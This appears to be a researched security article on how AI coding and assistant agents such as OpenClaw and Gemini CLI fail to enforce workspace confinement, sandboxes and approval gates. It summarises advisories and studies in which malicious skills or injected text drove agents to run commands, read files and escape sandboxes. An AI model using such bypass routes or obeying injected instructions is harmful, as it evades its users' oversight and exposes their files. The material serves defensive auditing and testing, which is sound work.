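IT-Huset's *Phase 3 — Security*, a third-party guide to OpenClaw, lists a fix for another defect, which let an agent bypass the sandbox by starting a new session in an alternative runtime called ACP. OpenClaw now blocks sandboxed sessions from starting ACP sessions. It also rejects any request for an ACP session that requires a sandbox, presumably because ACP can't provide one. An error is the right result here, since a session that silently ran without the sandbox would look the same to the user as a protected one.

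Even a single tool can accept a file's location in more than one argument. OSV's *CVE-2026-35668* describes how OpenClaw's media handling didn't apply the sandbox's path rules to every argument that could name a file. A sandboxed agent could therefore read files in other agents' workspaces, including files that held keys. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.24.

### A missing setting that turns the check off

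A path guard needs the workspace's location. If nobody has configured a workspace, the guard can refuse every path, use a default folder, or skip the check. The code-editing tools in PraisonAI, a Python framework for building agents, skipped the check, as outlined below.

```python
if workspace:
    check_inside(path, workspace)
open_file(path)
```

The variable `workspace` started out empty, and the check ran only after an application had called `set_workspace()`. GitLab's *GHSA-gcq3-mfvh-3x25* (2026), an advisory of 18 June, explains that an application that omitted the call could read and change files anywhere. The check itself worked, and developers who copied PraisonAI's official examples were protected because those examples set a workspace first. Developers who left out the call got no error, and ordinary use inside the project folder would have looked normal.

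PraisonAI had already corrected this mistake in another function. After an earlier advisory about writing files, its developers made that function use the current folder when no workspace was set, but the neighbouring read and edit tools kept the old behaviour until version 4.6.59.

Defaulting to the current folder is better than having no limit, but it is still a guess. If an application doesn't specify a folder and Ana starts it from her home folder, her home folder becomes the workspace. Raising an error instead would make the developer choose a folder, but it would also break programs that currently run without specifying one.

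### A mode that skips a restriction

Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has a `--yolo` mode that lets it act without asking for approval. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reports that this mode also ignored detailed tool allowlists in the user's settings. A user might have allowed the shell tool to run only `echo`, which prints text, but the tool would run any command in this mode.

The mistake may have happened because an allowlist can serve two purposes. In an interactive session, it can list the commands that need no prompt. If `--yolo` removes all prompts, that list is unnecessary, and a programmer could reasonably skip it. In an automated job, the list is supposed to contain the only commands that may run. Turning off prompts then makes the list more important, because no person is there to stop other commands.

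Google assumed the stricter meaning when it recommended a strict allowlist for jobs that sort bug reports from strangers, which might contain injected instructions. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Elad Meged of Novee Security, one of the people who reported the defect, tested it in the configuration Google recommended for untrusted input.

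The advisory also reports that in unattended runs, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder and loaded configuration and environment variables from it, although in interactive sessions it required a person's confirmation. A job that reviewed a stranger's pull request could therefore run with settings the stranger had chosen. OSV's entry gives the two problems a single severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

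Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has applied the allowlist in `--yolo` mode and required folders to be explicitly trusted in unattended runs. Google warned that some jobs that relied on the old behaviour might fail silently after the update. Someone rushing to fix such a job could declare every folder trusted, so Google tells maintainers to do this only if the job handles trusted input or they have hardened it.

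Meged thinks the general problem is that frameworks make a safety decision early and later components accept it without checking whether it still applies. He wants those components to check again at the point of use. This seems right for Gemini CLI, where a check just before each command ran would have covered every mode. Checking again would not have helped PraisonAI, where the check was already close to the file access but had no workspace to compare the path with.

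### A check on one component but not its helper

One operation can involve several steps, and a check on the most visible step may not cover the others. When OpenClaw replaced a file in its sandbox, it first wrote the new contents to a temporary file and then renamed that file over the old one. According to Endor Labs, a software security company, the last path check protected only the rename. OpenClaw had already created the temporary file without the same protection. Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw has created the temporary file inside the verified folder and renamed it from there.

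Browsers built into coding assistants had a related problem. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes Forever Security's 2026 study of five products. An ordinary browser stops a file opened from disk from reading the user's other files. The assistants' vendors had relaxed some browser rules so that an agent could preview a local project or read a tab. In Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code, the replacement limit on file access covered the page but not one of its helper components, so a local page could expose files outside the project. The built-in browser in OpenAI's Codex also had a file-access defect. Neither VS Code nor Codex had a fix on 29 October.

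### Defects and deliberate differences

A difference in protection between two similar tools isn't always a defect. In an enforcement failure, a rule covers the action, but the code that runs never checks the rule. In a policy-scope gap, the control works as designed, but its rules don't cover the action. Which one it is depends on what the developers promised, and that is sometimes unclear.

OpenClaw clearly failed to enforce its workspace restriction on the sandboxed patch tool. The description of `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` listed `apply_patch` among the tools it restricted, but the code didn't restrict it. Image loading is a less clear case. The description listed only read, write, edit and patch, so on a literal reading the setting had never covered images. OpenClaw still treated both image routes as failures to honour the setting, as most users would.

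The first patch defect, CVE-2026-32060, is the hardest to classify. Before the fix, the documentation said that patch paths were relative to the workspace root, which did not establish whether they could lead outside it. The read, write and edit tools had no workspace limit in ordinary sessions either. OpenClaw later described their unrestricted default as matching "legacy behavior". The fix therefore made the patch tool stricter than these similar tools.

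That difference remains in the documented defaults. Without a sandbox, the patch tool can't change a file outside the workspace, but the write tool can. The limit does little to stop a confused or manipulated model, because the model can switch tools. It is easier to justify for deletions, because the patch tool can delete files and the write and edit tools can't, but a model with shell access can still delete files through the shell.

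OpenClaw has also fixed the opposite error, in which the write and edit tools stayed inside the workspace even if the user had set `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` to `false`. A user reported this as a bug, and lailoo and velvet-shark, in *fix(tools): honor tools.fs.workspaceOnly=false for host write/edit (#28822)*, made the tools obey the setting. SaucePackets, in *fix(fs): honor unset tools.fs.workspaceOnly default (land #31128 by @SaucePackets)*, then fixed the same problem for users who had left it unset. The new tests require a write outside the workspace to succeed if the setting is missing, so the permissive default is clearly deliberate. The bug report fits Saltzer and Schroeder's remark that people soon notice a mechanism that wrongly refuses them.

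### The case for leaving confinement off

OpenClaw's maintainers justify their defaults by the use they expect. Their security guidance assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator for each gateway, the service that runs the agents. It recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust one another, ideally under separate user accounts or on separate machines. The project's policy on vulnerability reports follows the same principle and excludes prompt injection attacks unless they also get past a policy, login or sandbox boundary. For plug-ins, which are trusted like other local code, the policy requires evidence of a boundary bypass, such as a path-safety bypass.

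There is a good practical argument for the permissive default. A personal assistant may need to file a receipt in one folder and read a calendar in another, and a limit to one workspace would prevent both. A path guard also gives incomplete protection while the shell tool is unrestricted. Users who need isolation can turn on the sandbox. The maintainers' policy is also consistent, since they accept the permissive default but treat a failure of the optional limit as a security defect. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25408* (2026), which reproduces an advisory on a different path mismatch, argues that trusted users and non-default settings reduce the practical exposure, but still calls the mismatch a bypass.

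But trusting the operator doesn't make what the agent reads trustworthy. Even if Ana is the only person who gives her assistant instructions, it can still open a web page or an email written by someone else. If injected text then leads it to change a file outside the workspace, the reporting policy would probably exclude the case, because the default configuration has no workspace boundary for the attack to cross. A project that sets fewer limits by default will also have fewer events that count as vulnerabilities. That is a fair way to manage a reporting programme, but a low number of accepted reports wouldn't show that the defaults are safe.

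A tool that is off by default can also be turned on by default later. In March, the advisory for the sandboxed patch defect described the patch tool as experimental and disabled by default. OpenClaw's later documentation makes the tool available by default for OpenAI models. That doesn't reopen the repaired defect, but an argument about low exposure needs revisiting whenever a default changes.

Other frameworks are stricter by default. BESSER's agent framework rejects any path that leaves the workspace, and lets developers mark a workspace as read-only. In an agent project published by Sipeed, RinZ27 (2026) added a setting named `restrict_to_workspace`, which is on by default. It can be turned off because containerised installations needed wider access, and there the container can provide the boundary. Restricting access by default seems better for a coding agent, since most of its work is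 inside one project and an unexpected refusal is easy to notice. The choice is less clear for a general assistant, and OpenClaw's bug reports show that some users depend on wider access.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports about the built-in browsers in their coding assistants because the user had already trusted the project folder. Anthropic had made the same argument against Wiz's report. Gal Weizman of Forever Security replied in Help Net Security's article that these products are unusable with an untrusted project, so everyone accepts the prompt to trust it. He overstates the point when he says the prompt gives no protection, since some people will refuse a project they find suspicious. But if the product barely works without the agreement, clicking "Trust" is poor evidence that the user meant to expose files outside the folder. Anthropic also declined Forever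 Security's report of 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later, apparently about the same weakness.

### What a setting's name leads users to expect

Most people learn what a setting does from its name and perhaps one line of description, so a deliberate limit on its scope can mislead them as badly as a defect. According to Docker's documentation, an empty `allow_list` leaves the file tools unrestricted, though the name suggests that a list with no folders on it allows access to none. This behaviour is documented, so it isn't an enforcement failure, but a user who deletes the last entry to tighten access will remove the restriction.

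The name of Claude Code's `sandbox.enabled` setting is similarly misleading, because commands can still fall back to running outside the sandbox, as Anthropic documents. Another setting turns this fallback off, but it helps only people who already know about it.

A name can also count in the vendor's favour. Someone who starts Gemini CLI with `--yolo`, short for "you only live once", could expect it to override every other restriction. The name would have been fair warning if Google had not recommended using an allowlist in automated jobs, but that advice makes the old behaviour a defect.

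OpenClaw's two workspace settings are harder to interpret together. In the first version of the code, either setting was enough to confine the patch tool. According to the later advisory, setting `tools.exec.applyPatch.workspaceOnly` to `false` explicitly disables the patch tool's check, but the advisory doesn't specify what happens if the general setting is `true`. A user who needs opposite values can test the combination with a harmless file.

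The largest difference between a setting's name and its effect concerns the shell. The description of `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` covers only the file tools, so the shell's wider access is a policy-scope gap. If Ana turns the setting on, she could easily conclude that her agent works only in the workspace. To confine it that way, she would also have to run the shell in the sandbox and mount no folders there that she wants to keep from the agent.

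## How often do configured protections fail to apply?

In the most direct test available, researchers took 89 cases in which a malicious add-on had made an AI agent do something harmful and reran them with the strictest approval settings they could use in each agent. The attacks still succeeded in 31 cases (34.8%), 22 of them in OpenClaw. In the other seven agents, 9 of 65 succeeded (13.8%).

The test comes from *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), which covers 11 open-source agents. The add-ons were skills, which a user installs once and the agent can use in any later task. A malicious skill works much like a prompt injection, except that it stays on the machine and the framework presents it to the model as guidance.

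### How TrustProbe works

TrustProbe, the researchers' testing program, looks for routes by which text in a skill can control a sensitive operation. It has five steps.

1. It reads the agent's source code and finds calls that could do harm, such as one that runs a command or opens a file. From each call it traces backwards through the functions that lead there.
2. For each route, a language model writes a skill with a plausible task and a unique marker in the part that an attacker would control.
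3. The agent runs the skill in a fresh session while TrustProbe records the sensitive calls, their arguments and the functions that led to them.
4. If the marker doesn't arrive, the model revises the skill. Each group of routes gets at most eight rounds or 15 minutes.
5. A case counts only if the marker reached the operation along the expected route and separate evidence confirms a harmful effect, such as a change to a test file.

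The first step found 1,566 routes in the 11 agents, and 104 of them passed the last step. The skill ran a command in 49 of these cases, disclosed a file in 27, changed a file in 22, sent a network request in five and ran code in one. The tests used only harmless commands and invented secrets. The campaign took 45 hours, and writing and revising the skills cost $2.19 in model fees, not counting the agents' own use of the model.

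Wang and colleagues count routes rather than programming mistakes, so one missing check can produce many cases. The true total for these agents is probably higher than 104, because the tests reached only 98 of the 202 sensitive functions within their limits.

Some people would not call all 104 cases vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues count a case when text from a skill reaches a sensitive operation even though nothing has validated the text for that use, the user hasn't agreed to that kind of use, and the framework no longer records where the text came from. OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* lists "plugins execute code" among its examples of false alarms, and the project's maintainers would probably say the same of many skills. The second run of the 89 cases is less open to this objection because it tests whether a control the user has turned on makes any difference.

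### The approval replay

In the first round, Wang and colleagues ran most agents in their most permissive unattended mode, which they say is common for long jobs. In the replay, they turned on approval and kept the skill, model and agent version the same. Nobody was there to answer approval prompts, so settings that normally require a person's approval in effect refused the action.

| Agent | Setting in the replay | Cases | Still succeeded |
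|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Every command needs approval | 24 | 22 (91.7%) |
| OpenCode | Shell commands and edits need approval | 17 | 0 |
| Hermes Agent | A deny rule that matches everything | 16 | 1 (6.3%) |
| Kimi Code CLI | Deny rules for the shell, write and edit tools | 12 | 6 (50.0%) |
| Qwen Code | Default approval mode | 8 | 1 (12.5%) |
| Cline | Automatic approval off | 7 | 0 |
| Pi Coding Agent | An extension that blocks the shell, write and edit tools | 3 | 1 (33.3%) |
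| Mistral Vibe | Automatic approval off | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 89 | 31 (34.8%) |

The other 15 of the 104 cases belong to Pochi, DB-GPT and Agent Zero, which had no approval settings to turn on in the mode tested.

OpenCode, Cline and Mistral Vibe had no survivors, so an approval gate can stop this kind of attack. But these results don't show that the gates covered every tool. OpenCode's setting named only shell commands and edits, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how its other tools would have fared.

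### Six causes behind 31 cases

The 31 survivors come from only six gaps, two of them in OpenClaw. The last column gives a check that would close each one.

| Agent | Cases | What went unchecked | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code CLI | 6 | The framework accepted the user's deny rules but never loaded them | Load the rules at start-up, and refuse to run without them |
| OpenClaw | 3 | One route for running commands skipped the approval settings | Check at a point that every route passes |
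| OpenClaw | 19 | The approval settings covered only commands, and workspace confinement was off | Approval or confinement for the file tools |
| Pi Coding Agent | 1 | The gate did not cover the read tool | Add the read tool to the gate |
| Hermes Agent | 1 | A search tool started its own process outside the gate | Check whenever the framework starts a process |
| Qwen Code | 1 | A process started internally for a search ran outside the gate | The same |

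Wang and colleagues classify the nine cases in the first two rows as enforcement failures. The logs of those runs contain no approval event before the harm. The other 22 cases are policy-scope gaps. The paper doesn't mention fixes for any of the six, so some may still be open.

The Kimi Code CLI defect is the most misleading of them, because a user could write a deny rule, get no error and reasonably assume that it worked. Harmless tasks would have run just as smoothly with or without the rule.

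The two search tools are hard to classify. The user of Hermes Agent had denied everything, and the user of Qwen Code had a gate that blocked the search tool itself. In both cases a process started anyway, because the check applied to the tool the model called and not to the process that ran the search. Most users would say their rule covered that process too. Counting both cases as enforcement failures would raise that group from 9 to 11 and lower the other from 22 to 20.

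File disclosure survived most often, in 14 of 20 cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to policies that sort tools by whether they change anything, so that reading counts as harmless even if the file holds passwords. Claude Code's list of commands that need no approval rests on similar reasoning. But 13 of the 14 surviving cases were in OpenClaw. The other agents had at most seven disclosure cases between them, and one survived, so the 70% survival rate mostly reflects OpenClaw.

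In three agents, the framework checks whether something came from a skill, but only to loosen the approval rules. OpenClaw, for instance, has a setting that lets programs bundled with a skill run without an approval prompt.

### How far to trust the 34.8%

The choice of settings for OpenClaw affects the figure most. Wang and colleagues used its strictest command approval but left `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` off, which is the default. They are right that the file tools have no approval step of their own, but users could have turned on this setting to protect files. Their account implies that it would have stopped all 19 of the file cases, which would have reduced the total to 12 of 89, or 13.5%. The OpenClaw result is therefore a fair measure of what happens to someone who turns on approval and expects it to cover everything, but not of OpenClaw at its strictest settings.

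The one surviving case in Pi Coding Agent has a similar weakness. The agent has no built-in gate for unattended runs, so the researchers adapted an official example that didn't cover reading.

Of the 58 cases that did not succeed, 40 showed evidence that the control had blocked the action. In the other 18, the attack didn't happen again. Wang and colleagues rightly don't credit the control for these, since a model can act differently on each run. Leaving out those 18 raises the control's failure rate to 31 of 71, or 44%. If all 18 would have succeeded on another attempt, the rate would be 55%. A second run with approval still off would have shown how often cases disappear by chance, but the paper doesn't report one.

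All the runs used the same model, deepseek-v4-flash, to run the agents and to write the test skills. A more cautious model might follow fewer of the malicious instructions, but it wouldn't restore a missing check. None of the 11 agents turns on an operating-system sandbox by default, and all except DB-GPT, which isolates the code it runs, were tested without one. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who use a sandbox.

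No person was present to answer the approval prompts, so each one became a refusal. This probably makes approval look more effective than it is in an interactive session, where a person would approve some of the prompts. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved even a dangerous command.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether real skills use the vulnerable routes they had found. They installed 633 skills from public collections and ran them 2,963 times across the agents. In 743 runs (25.1%), content from the skill reached a sensitive operation along one of these routes. This figure measures exposure and doesn't imply malice, since a skill that converts documents, for example, has to open files. The researchers then made small changes to copies of 15 skills and turned each into a working attack. These results show that such attacks are possible, but they don't give a success rate because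 the researchers picked skills that suited the changes.

Sending the same text as an ordinary message worked much less often, in 33 of the 104 cases. In OpenClaw it worked in one of 24. Much of this seems to be because OpenClaw tells the model to look through the installed skills and follow any that match the task. Some of the drop may again be chance, since attacks already known to have worked once are being compared with a fresh attempt.

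### Possible routes and real ones

An easier way to estimate how often checks are missing is to count the routes in the code that lead to a sensitive operation. Wang and colleagues tried this with LLMSmith, an existing static analyser, which examines code without running it. Of its 333 reports on the four agents written in Python, 328 (98.5%) were false positives. It found 5 of the 20 cases that TrustProbe had confirmed in those agents.

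The comparison favours TrustProbe. The tools were scored against TrustProbe's own findings, so it automatically gets 100%. LLMSmith also recognises only a few functions that run code or commands, so it could not find most file access. A second competing tool, AgentFuzz, sends prompts to a running agent. It found nothing in about 2,425 attempts over 57 hours, but it was built for older programs without skills.

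TrustProbe's own results support the lesson about static analysis even without LLMSmith. Its first step also examines code without running it, and only 6.6% of the routes it listed led to confirmed harm. Some of the other 93.4% may also be unsafe, because the tests may have missed them. But most reports would still have been wrong if every listed route had been reported as a defect.

### Other tests across several products

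Few researchers have measured whether deployed controls work. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two such papers. In one of them, between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub were found to be fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

Two other studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to OpenClaw. *ParseGap* (2026) traced the failures of eight production coding agents to 17 root causes, of which 15 were enforcement defects and two were permissive defaults for unattended runs. In TrustProbe's replay, only two of the six causes were enforcement failures, so the share of enforcement failures evidently depends on which part of an agent a study examines.

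*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks without using a language model. In all five that can ask for approval before an action, a second action started alongside the first could take effect while approval for the first was still pending. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say whether this is a bug or a design choice, since the documentation implies that everything stops but doesn't promise it. The gap may matter less in ordinary use, because the models made their changes one at a time on a more realistic benchmark of customer-service tasks.

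### The 470 advisories against OpenClaw

OpenClaw's list of security advisories is the longest public record for any one framework. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 of them, from 31 January to 15 April 2026, by the part of the system they affected. A February snapshot contained 190.

| Part of OpenClaw | February | April | Share in April |
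|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels, such as Telegram and Slack | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command approval rules | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools for files, commands and the browser | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container sandbox | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plug-ins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that reaches the model | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Operating system, model provider and messages between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |

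About half of the advisories concern the gateway and the messaging channels, where many of the defects affect who may give the agent instructions. The rows for command approval, tools and the sandbox make up 39%, but they also include issues such as browser access and excessive memory use.

The February snapshot has a finer breakdown. Eight of its 190 advisories were about paths that led outside the folder they should have stayed in, and an unstated number of the 17 sandbox advisories were about workspace boundaries. Defects in workspace confinement therefore made up between 4% and 13% of the advisories in that snapshot.

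Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the dominant pattern is a separate check at each place in the code that needs one, instead of a shared boundary. Their clearest example is the messaging channels. OpenClaw supported 15 platforms, and the code for each decided in its own way whether a sender was on the user's list of trusted people. Thirteen advisories describe code that accepted a name the sender could change instead of a permanent account number. In the two cases they examine most closely, on Telegram and Nextcloud Talk, the fix removed the comparison by name. OpenClaw's file tools had the same problem on a smaller scale.

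A later study, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), analysed users' complaints in 162 Reddit posts and 180 security issues on OpenClaw's GitHub page. It matched each one to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, which gave 521 labels of 59 types. Problems with access control were the most common, with 35.3% of the labels, followed by exposure of sensitive data (18.4%) and injection (16.7%).

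These percentages describe what people worry about, and Akhond and colleagues do not present the reports as confirmed vulnerabilities. Reddit posts received about two labels each and GitHub issues about one, so each Reddit post counts for more. The "access" category also covers weak passwords and gateways left open to the internet, as well as agents that exceed their permissions. The study is consistent with the view that permissions are OpenClaw's main difficulty, but it can't be used to determine how often a configured permission fails.

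### Why a count of advisories also measures scrutiny

The 470 advisories arrived unevenly. A coordinated audit produced 73 in the first 17 days, or about four a day. Another 150 followed in the next 12 days, in February, or more than twelve a day. The remaining 247 came over the next six and a half weeks, at about five a day. The rate probably rose in February because more people were examining the code, not because the code had become worse.

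Security researchers had reason to look for vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), it became the most-starred software project on GitHub on 3 March, about a month after it took its present name. Its maintainers complain that every numbered vulnerability in the project is "a career trophy". The security company AISLE has advertised itself in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, and one determined team like this can raise the total number of reported vulnerabilities.

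The total also depends on what one counts. CVE numbers are the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities, and only some advisories have one.

| Measure | Total | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published CVE numbers, in public trackers | More than 10 | April | Li and colleagues |
| Advisories in public trackers | More than 100 | April | Li and colleagues |
| Advisories in the study by architecture | 470 | 15 April | Suwansathit and colleagues |
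| Published advisories on GitHub | 535 | 30 April | OpenClaw |
| All reports on GitHub | 1,309 | 30 April | OpenClaw |

IBM observes that OpenClaw's defects were disclosed faster than they were assigned CVE numbers. A company whose security software relies on those numbers could therefore miss many of the defects.

The last two rows differ mainly because OpenClaw had closed 746 reports (57%) as invalid. The maintainers rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Some of these were plainly weak, such as the complaint that people can run commands through an agent built to run them. But the maintainers judge validity by their own policy, and a project with a stricter policy might have accepted more of these reports.

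The structure of the code also affects the number of advisories. OpenClaw's mistake about changeable names led to 13 advisories because developers had written the check separately for each platform. If they had put the check in a shared function, the same mistake could have exposed as many platforms but produced only one advisory.

For these reasons, a framework with few advisories isn't necessarily safer than OpenClaw. TrustProbe at least applied the same procedure to every agent, and its counts of confirmed cases didn't follow the agents' popularity. Pochi, with about 100 stars on GitHub, had 13 confirmed cases, while Cline, with 67,500, had seven.

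## How do developers and researchers find a tool that lacks a check?

A developer can find a gap in her own framework by comparing the checks on similar tools. Normal use is unlikely to reveal a gap, and she can't tell from other projects' advisories whether her framework has one.

### Comparing the tools in a table

The review has four steps.

1. List every route by which the framework can reach a file, start a process or make a network connection.
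2. For each route, record the path guard, deny rules, approval rule and sandbox that apply to it.
3. Compare the rows for routes that do similar things.
4. Ask the maintainer about each difference that the documentation doesn't explain.

Listing every route that needs a check can be difficult because some routes aren't tools. GitLab's advisory database includes three such routes in OpenClaw that lacked a proper check on a file's location: the code that saved browser downloads, a messaging extension that attached local files, and the installer for skills. The model had no tool for browser downloads, so a reviewer who worked only from the model's tool list would have missed that route and probably the other two. It is safer to search the code for every call that opens a file, starts a process or makes a connection, and then trace each one back to whatever triggers it.

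An incomplete list also weakens any guarantee about a central check. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard that compares each tool call with the authority granted for the session. In the main test, the guard stopped all 1,008 workflows it should have stopped, while the best simpler method missed 509. But the guarantee covers only actions that pass through the guard, so someone still has to establish which actions do.

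The next table shows the result for a small invented framework. The whole framework runs in an operating-system sandbox that blocks writes outside the workspace but allows most reads.

| Tool | Path guard | Deny rules | Approval rule | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Path argument | Path argument | Runs without a prompt | Yes |
| Search | Starting folder and each result | Each result | Runs without a prompt | Yes |
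| Write | Path argument | Path argument | Prompts | Yes |
| Edit | Path argument | Path argument | Prompts | Yes |
| Apply patch | Every path in the patch | Every path in the patch | Prompts | Yes |
| Load image | | Path argument | Runs without a prompt | Yes |
| Run command | | File names in the command | Prompts | Yes |

Of the two empty cells, only the one for the image tool is a defect. Like the read tool, the image tool takes a path and runs without an approval prompt. The sandbox doesn't block reads, so the tool can load a picture from almost anywhere on the machine. According to the documentation, the file tools stay in the workspace, with no exception for images. When the reviewer asks, the maintainer confirms that nobody added the guard.

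The command tool's cell is empty by design. A command may not contain a path to check, so the developers made every command require approval and documented the decision. The maintainer should keep that reason with the table, because it will no longer hold if someone adds a mode that approves commands automatically.

Each table covers only one configuration, so the reviewer needs a second table for sessions without the sandbox. OpenClaw's patch tool, for example, originally checked paths in sandboxed sessions but not in ordinary ones.

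Research on Android supports asking about a difference in checks before calling it a defect. *ACMiner* (2019) compared the permission checks on different entry points to Android's system services, and 423 of the inconsistencies it found were not vulnerabilities. In 189 of these, the entry points did different things. Another 66 came from checks that used different arguments, and 20 came from bugs in ACMiner. But 16 could have become vulnerabilities after a later update, so even a harmless difference may be worth fixing.

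*Beyond Sensitive APIs* (2026) used this kind of analysis and reports 819 vulnerable paths in apps preinstalled by ten Android vendors, who have confirmed many of the findings. The study examined each place where an app calls a function, because an ordinary function can become sensitive depending on the data it receives. An agent framework's table should likewise have a row for each route, even if several routes call the same file function.

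### Turning the table into tests

A table goes out of date when the code changes, but a test suite can run after every change. The suite creates a temporary folder with a small workspace and a separate outside area. The outside area holds a tiny picture and a text file containing a random marker. The suite then tries to reach the outside area through every tool, using the same six kinds of path.

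| Path case | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| `..` steps to an outside file | The guard doesn't normalise the path |
| Absolute path to an outside file | The tool accepts absolute paths unchecked |
| File in a sibling folder whose name begins with the workspace's name | The guard compares text prefixes |
| Symbolic link to an outside file | The guard doesn't resolve links |
| File below a link to an outside folder | The guard checks only the last part of the path |
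| Link to a missing outside file | The guard mishandles dangling links |

With seven tools, six path cases and two execution modes (sandboxed and ordinary), there are 7 × 6 × 2 = 84 tests.

Each tool needs a short adapter that puts the path where the tool reads it, such as in an argument or inside the text of a patch. The test then checks what the tool did, because a tool could return an error after writing a file. The outside files must be unchanged, no new file may have appeared outside the workspace, and the tool's result must not contain the marker or the picture.

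The command tool needs a different expected result. Each of its 12 tests passes if the gate holds the command for approval, which the test never gives. The image tool from the table would fail ten of its 12 tests, five in each mode. It would pass the other two, which use the dangling link, only because there is no picture to load. Each tool also needs a few tests with permitted paths, since a tool that refused everything would pass all the others.

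The test's outside area also has to be somewhere that the rules protect. Codex lets commands write to the system's temporary folders by default, so a sandbox test that uses one of them as the outside area could report a permitted write as an escape.

The suite should take its list of tools from the live registry, which is the list the framework itself uses when it runs.

```python
for tool in registry.all_tools():
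    for path in outside_paths:
        for mode in ("sandboxed", "ordinary"):
            run_test(tool, path, mode)
```

With the live registry, an eighth tool gets its 12 tests as soon as it is registered, for a total of 96. Those tests fail until someone writes an adapter or records why the tool doesn't need one. If the developers kept a separate list in the test file instead, someone who forgot a new tool's path guard could just as easily forget to add the tool to the list, and the suite would still pass.

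Even a live registry can be missing tools during a test. OpenClaw's patch tool was optional, and Claude Code's search tools vary by operating system. The test suite therefore has to turn on every optional tool and run on every supported system. Developers still have to manually add routes that aren't tools, such as OpenClaw's loader for images mentioned in a prompt.

Tests can compare approval decisions in the same way. OSV (2026) describes a defect in which OpenClaw's approval check could interpret a command differently from the code that ran it. Since version 2026.2.23, both have used the same planned arguments. The fix also added regression tests and "parity fixtures", which are presumably shared examples for which separate pieces of code must produce the same result.

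### Following data through the code

Tests cover only the routes that someone has included. Static data-flow analysis can find others by examining the code. The analyst defines sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and sinks, operations that could do harm. The analyser follows the data from source to sink and reports routes that lack an adequate check.

Endor Labs used this method to find the missing workspace check in OpenClaw's patch tool. The company sells the analyser, so its account of the discovery, *AI SAST Finding* (Kennedy, 2026), is also advertising. The source was the text of a patch. The analyser followed it through the code that extracts each file path to the function that resolves the path. If the session had a sandbox folder, that function checked the path against it. Otherwise, the path went unchecked to the sinks, the functions that write and delete files.

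This showed that the check was missing, but not that anyone could exploit the gap, because a model chooses the tool's arguments, so Kennedy had to test that by hand. In nine of ten approaches, the model refused, corrected the path or replied without calling the tool. In the tenth, the tool wrote a file outside the workspace. The same call failed in a session with the sandbox check, so the model's behavior had been the main barrier in ordinary sessions.

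The number of users exposed is less clear. Kennedy writes that the patch tool is on by default, which contradicts OpenClaw's March advisory. Endor Labs updated Kennedy's post in November, so it may describe a later default.

Endor Labs found seven OpenClaw defects in this campaign, but that count doesn't show how many the analyser missed. In Endor Labs' own benchmark, the analyser found 43.5% of the known defects, compared with 21.1% for CodeQL, a widely used analyser.

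The company also argues that analysers designed for ordinary web applications can't detect defects that depend on how a model's output reaches a tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. An academic test supports only part of this claim. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 229 OpenClaw advisories published before April to write new rules for CodeQL and Semgrep, another common analyser. They then tested both analysers on 217 later advisories.

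| Analyser | Detected with standard rules | Detected with agent-specific rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The analysers missed most of the defects with their standard rules but detected far more with rules written for agents. The improvement was greatest for mistakes with a recognisable form. Across all 446 advisories, Semgrep's standard rules detected none of the 15 defects involving symbolic links, while the expanded set detected 13. Incomplete lists of forbidden items remained difficult to detect, with rates of 38% and 50%, because code with an entry missing looks just like code with a complete list.

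The scoring was lenient. A defect counted as detected if the analyser reported anything in a file that the fix later changed, even if the report was about a different problem. On the current OpenClaw code, the new rules produced about 3,500 reports in Semgrep and 3,750 in CodeQL. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 of these and judged six (12%) to be correct. All six came from narrow rules, such as one that looks for path comparisons based only on a prefix.

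One common cause of false alarms was a guard in a separate helper function that the rule didn't recognise. Moving path checks into shared code is usually good design, but it can therefore produce more false alarms. Running the suspected routes, as TrustProbe does, can show which reports are false.

### Why a finding needs a trust model

A finding may describe the code correctly and still not identify a defect. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a scan of OpenClaw with agent-audit, a static scanner that some of them helped to write. The scanner produced 680 raw findings and automatically classed 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives. It listed 31 of the rest as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review.

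Software sorted the findings, and the paper describes no manual check of the 615, so the 90.4% is not a measured error rate. The scan also provides little evidence about workspace confinement, because 58 of the 65 remaining findings concerned exposed credentials and the other seven concerned running code.

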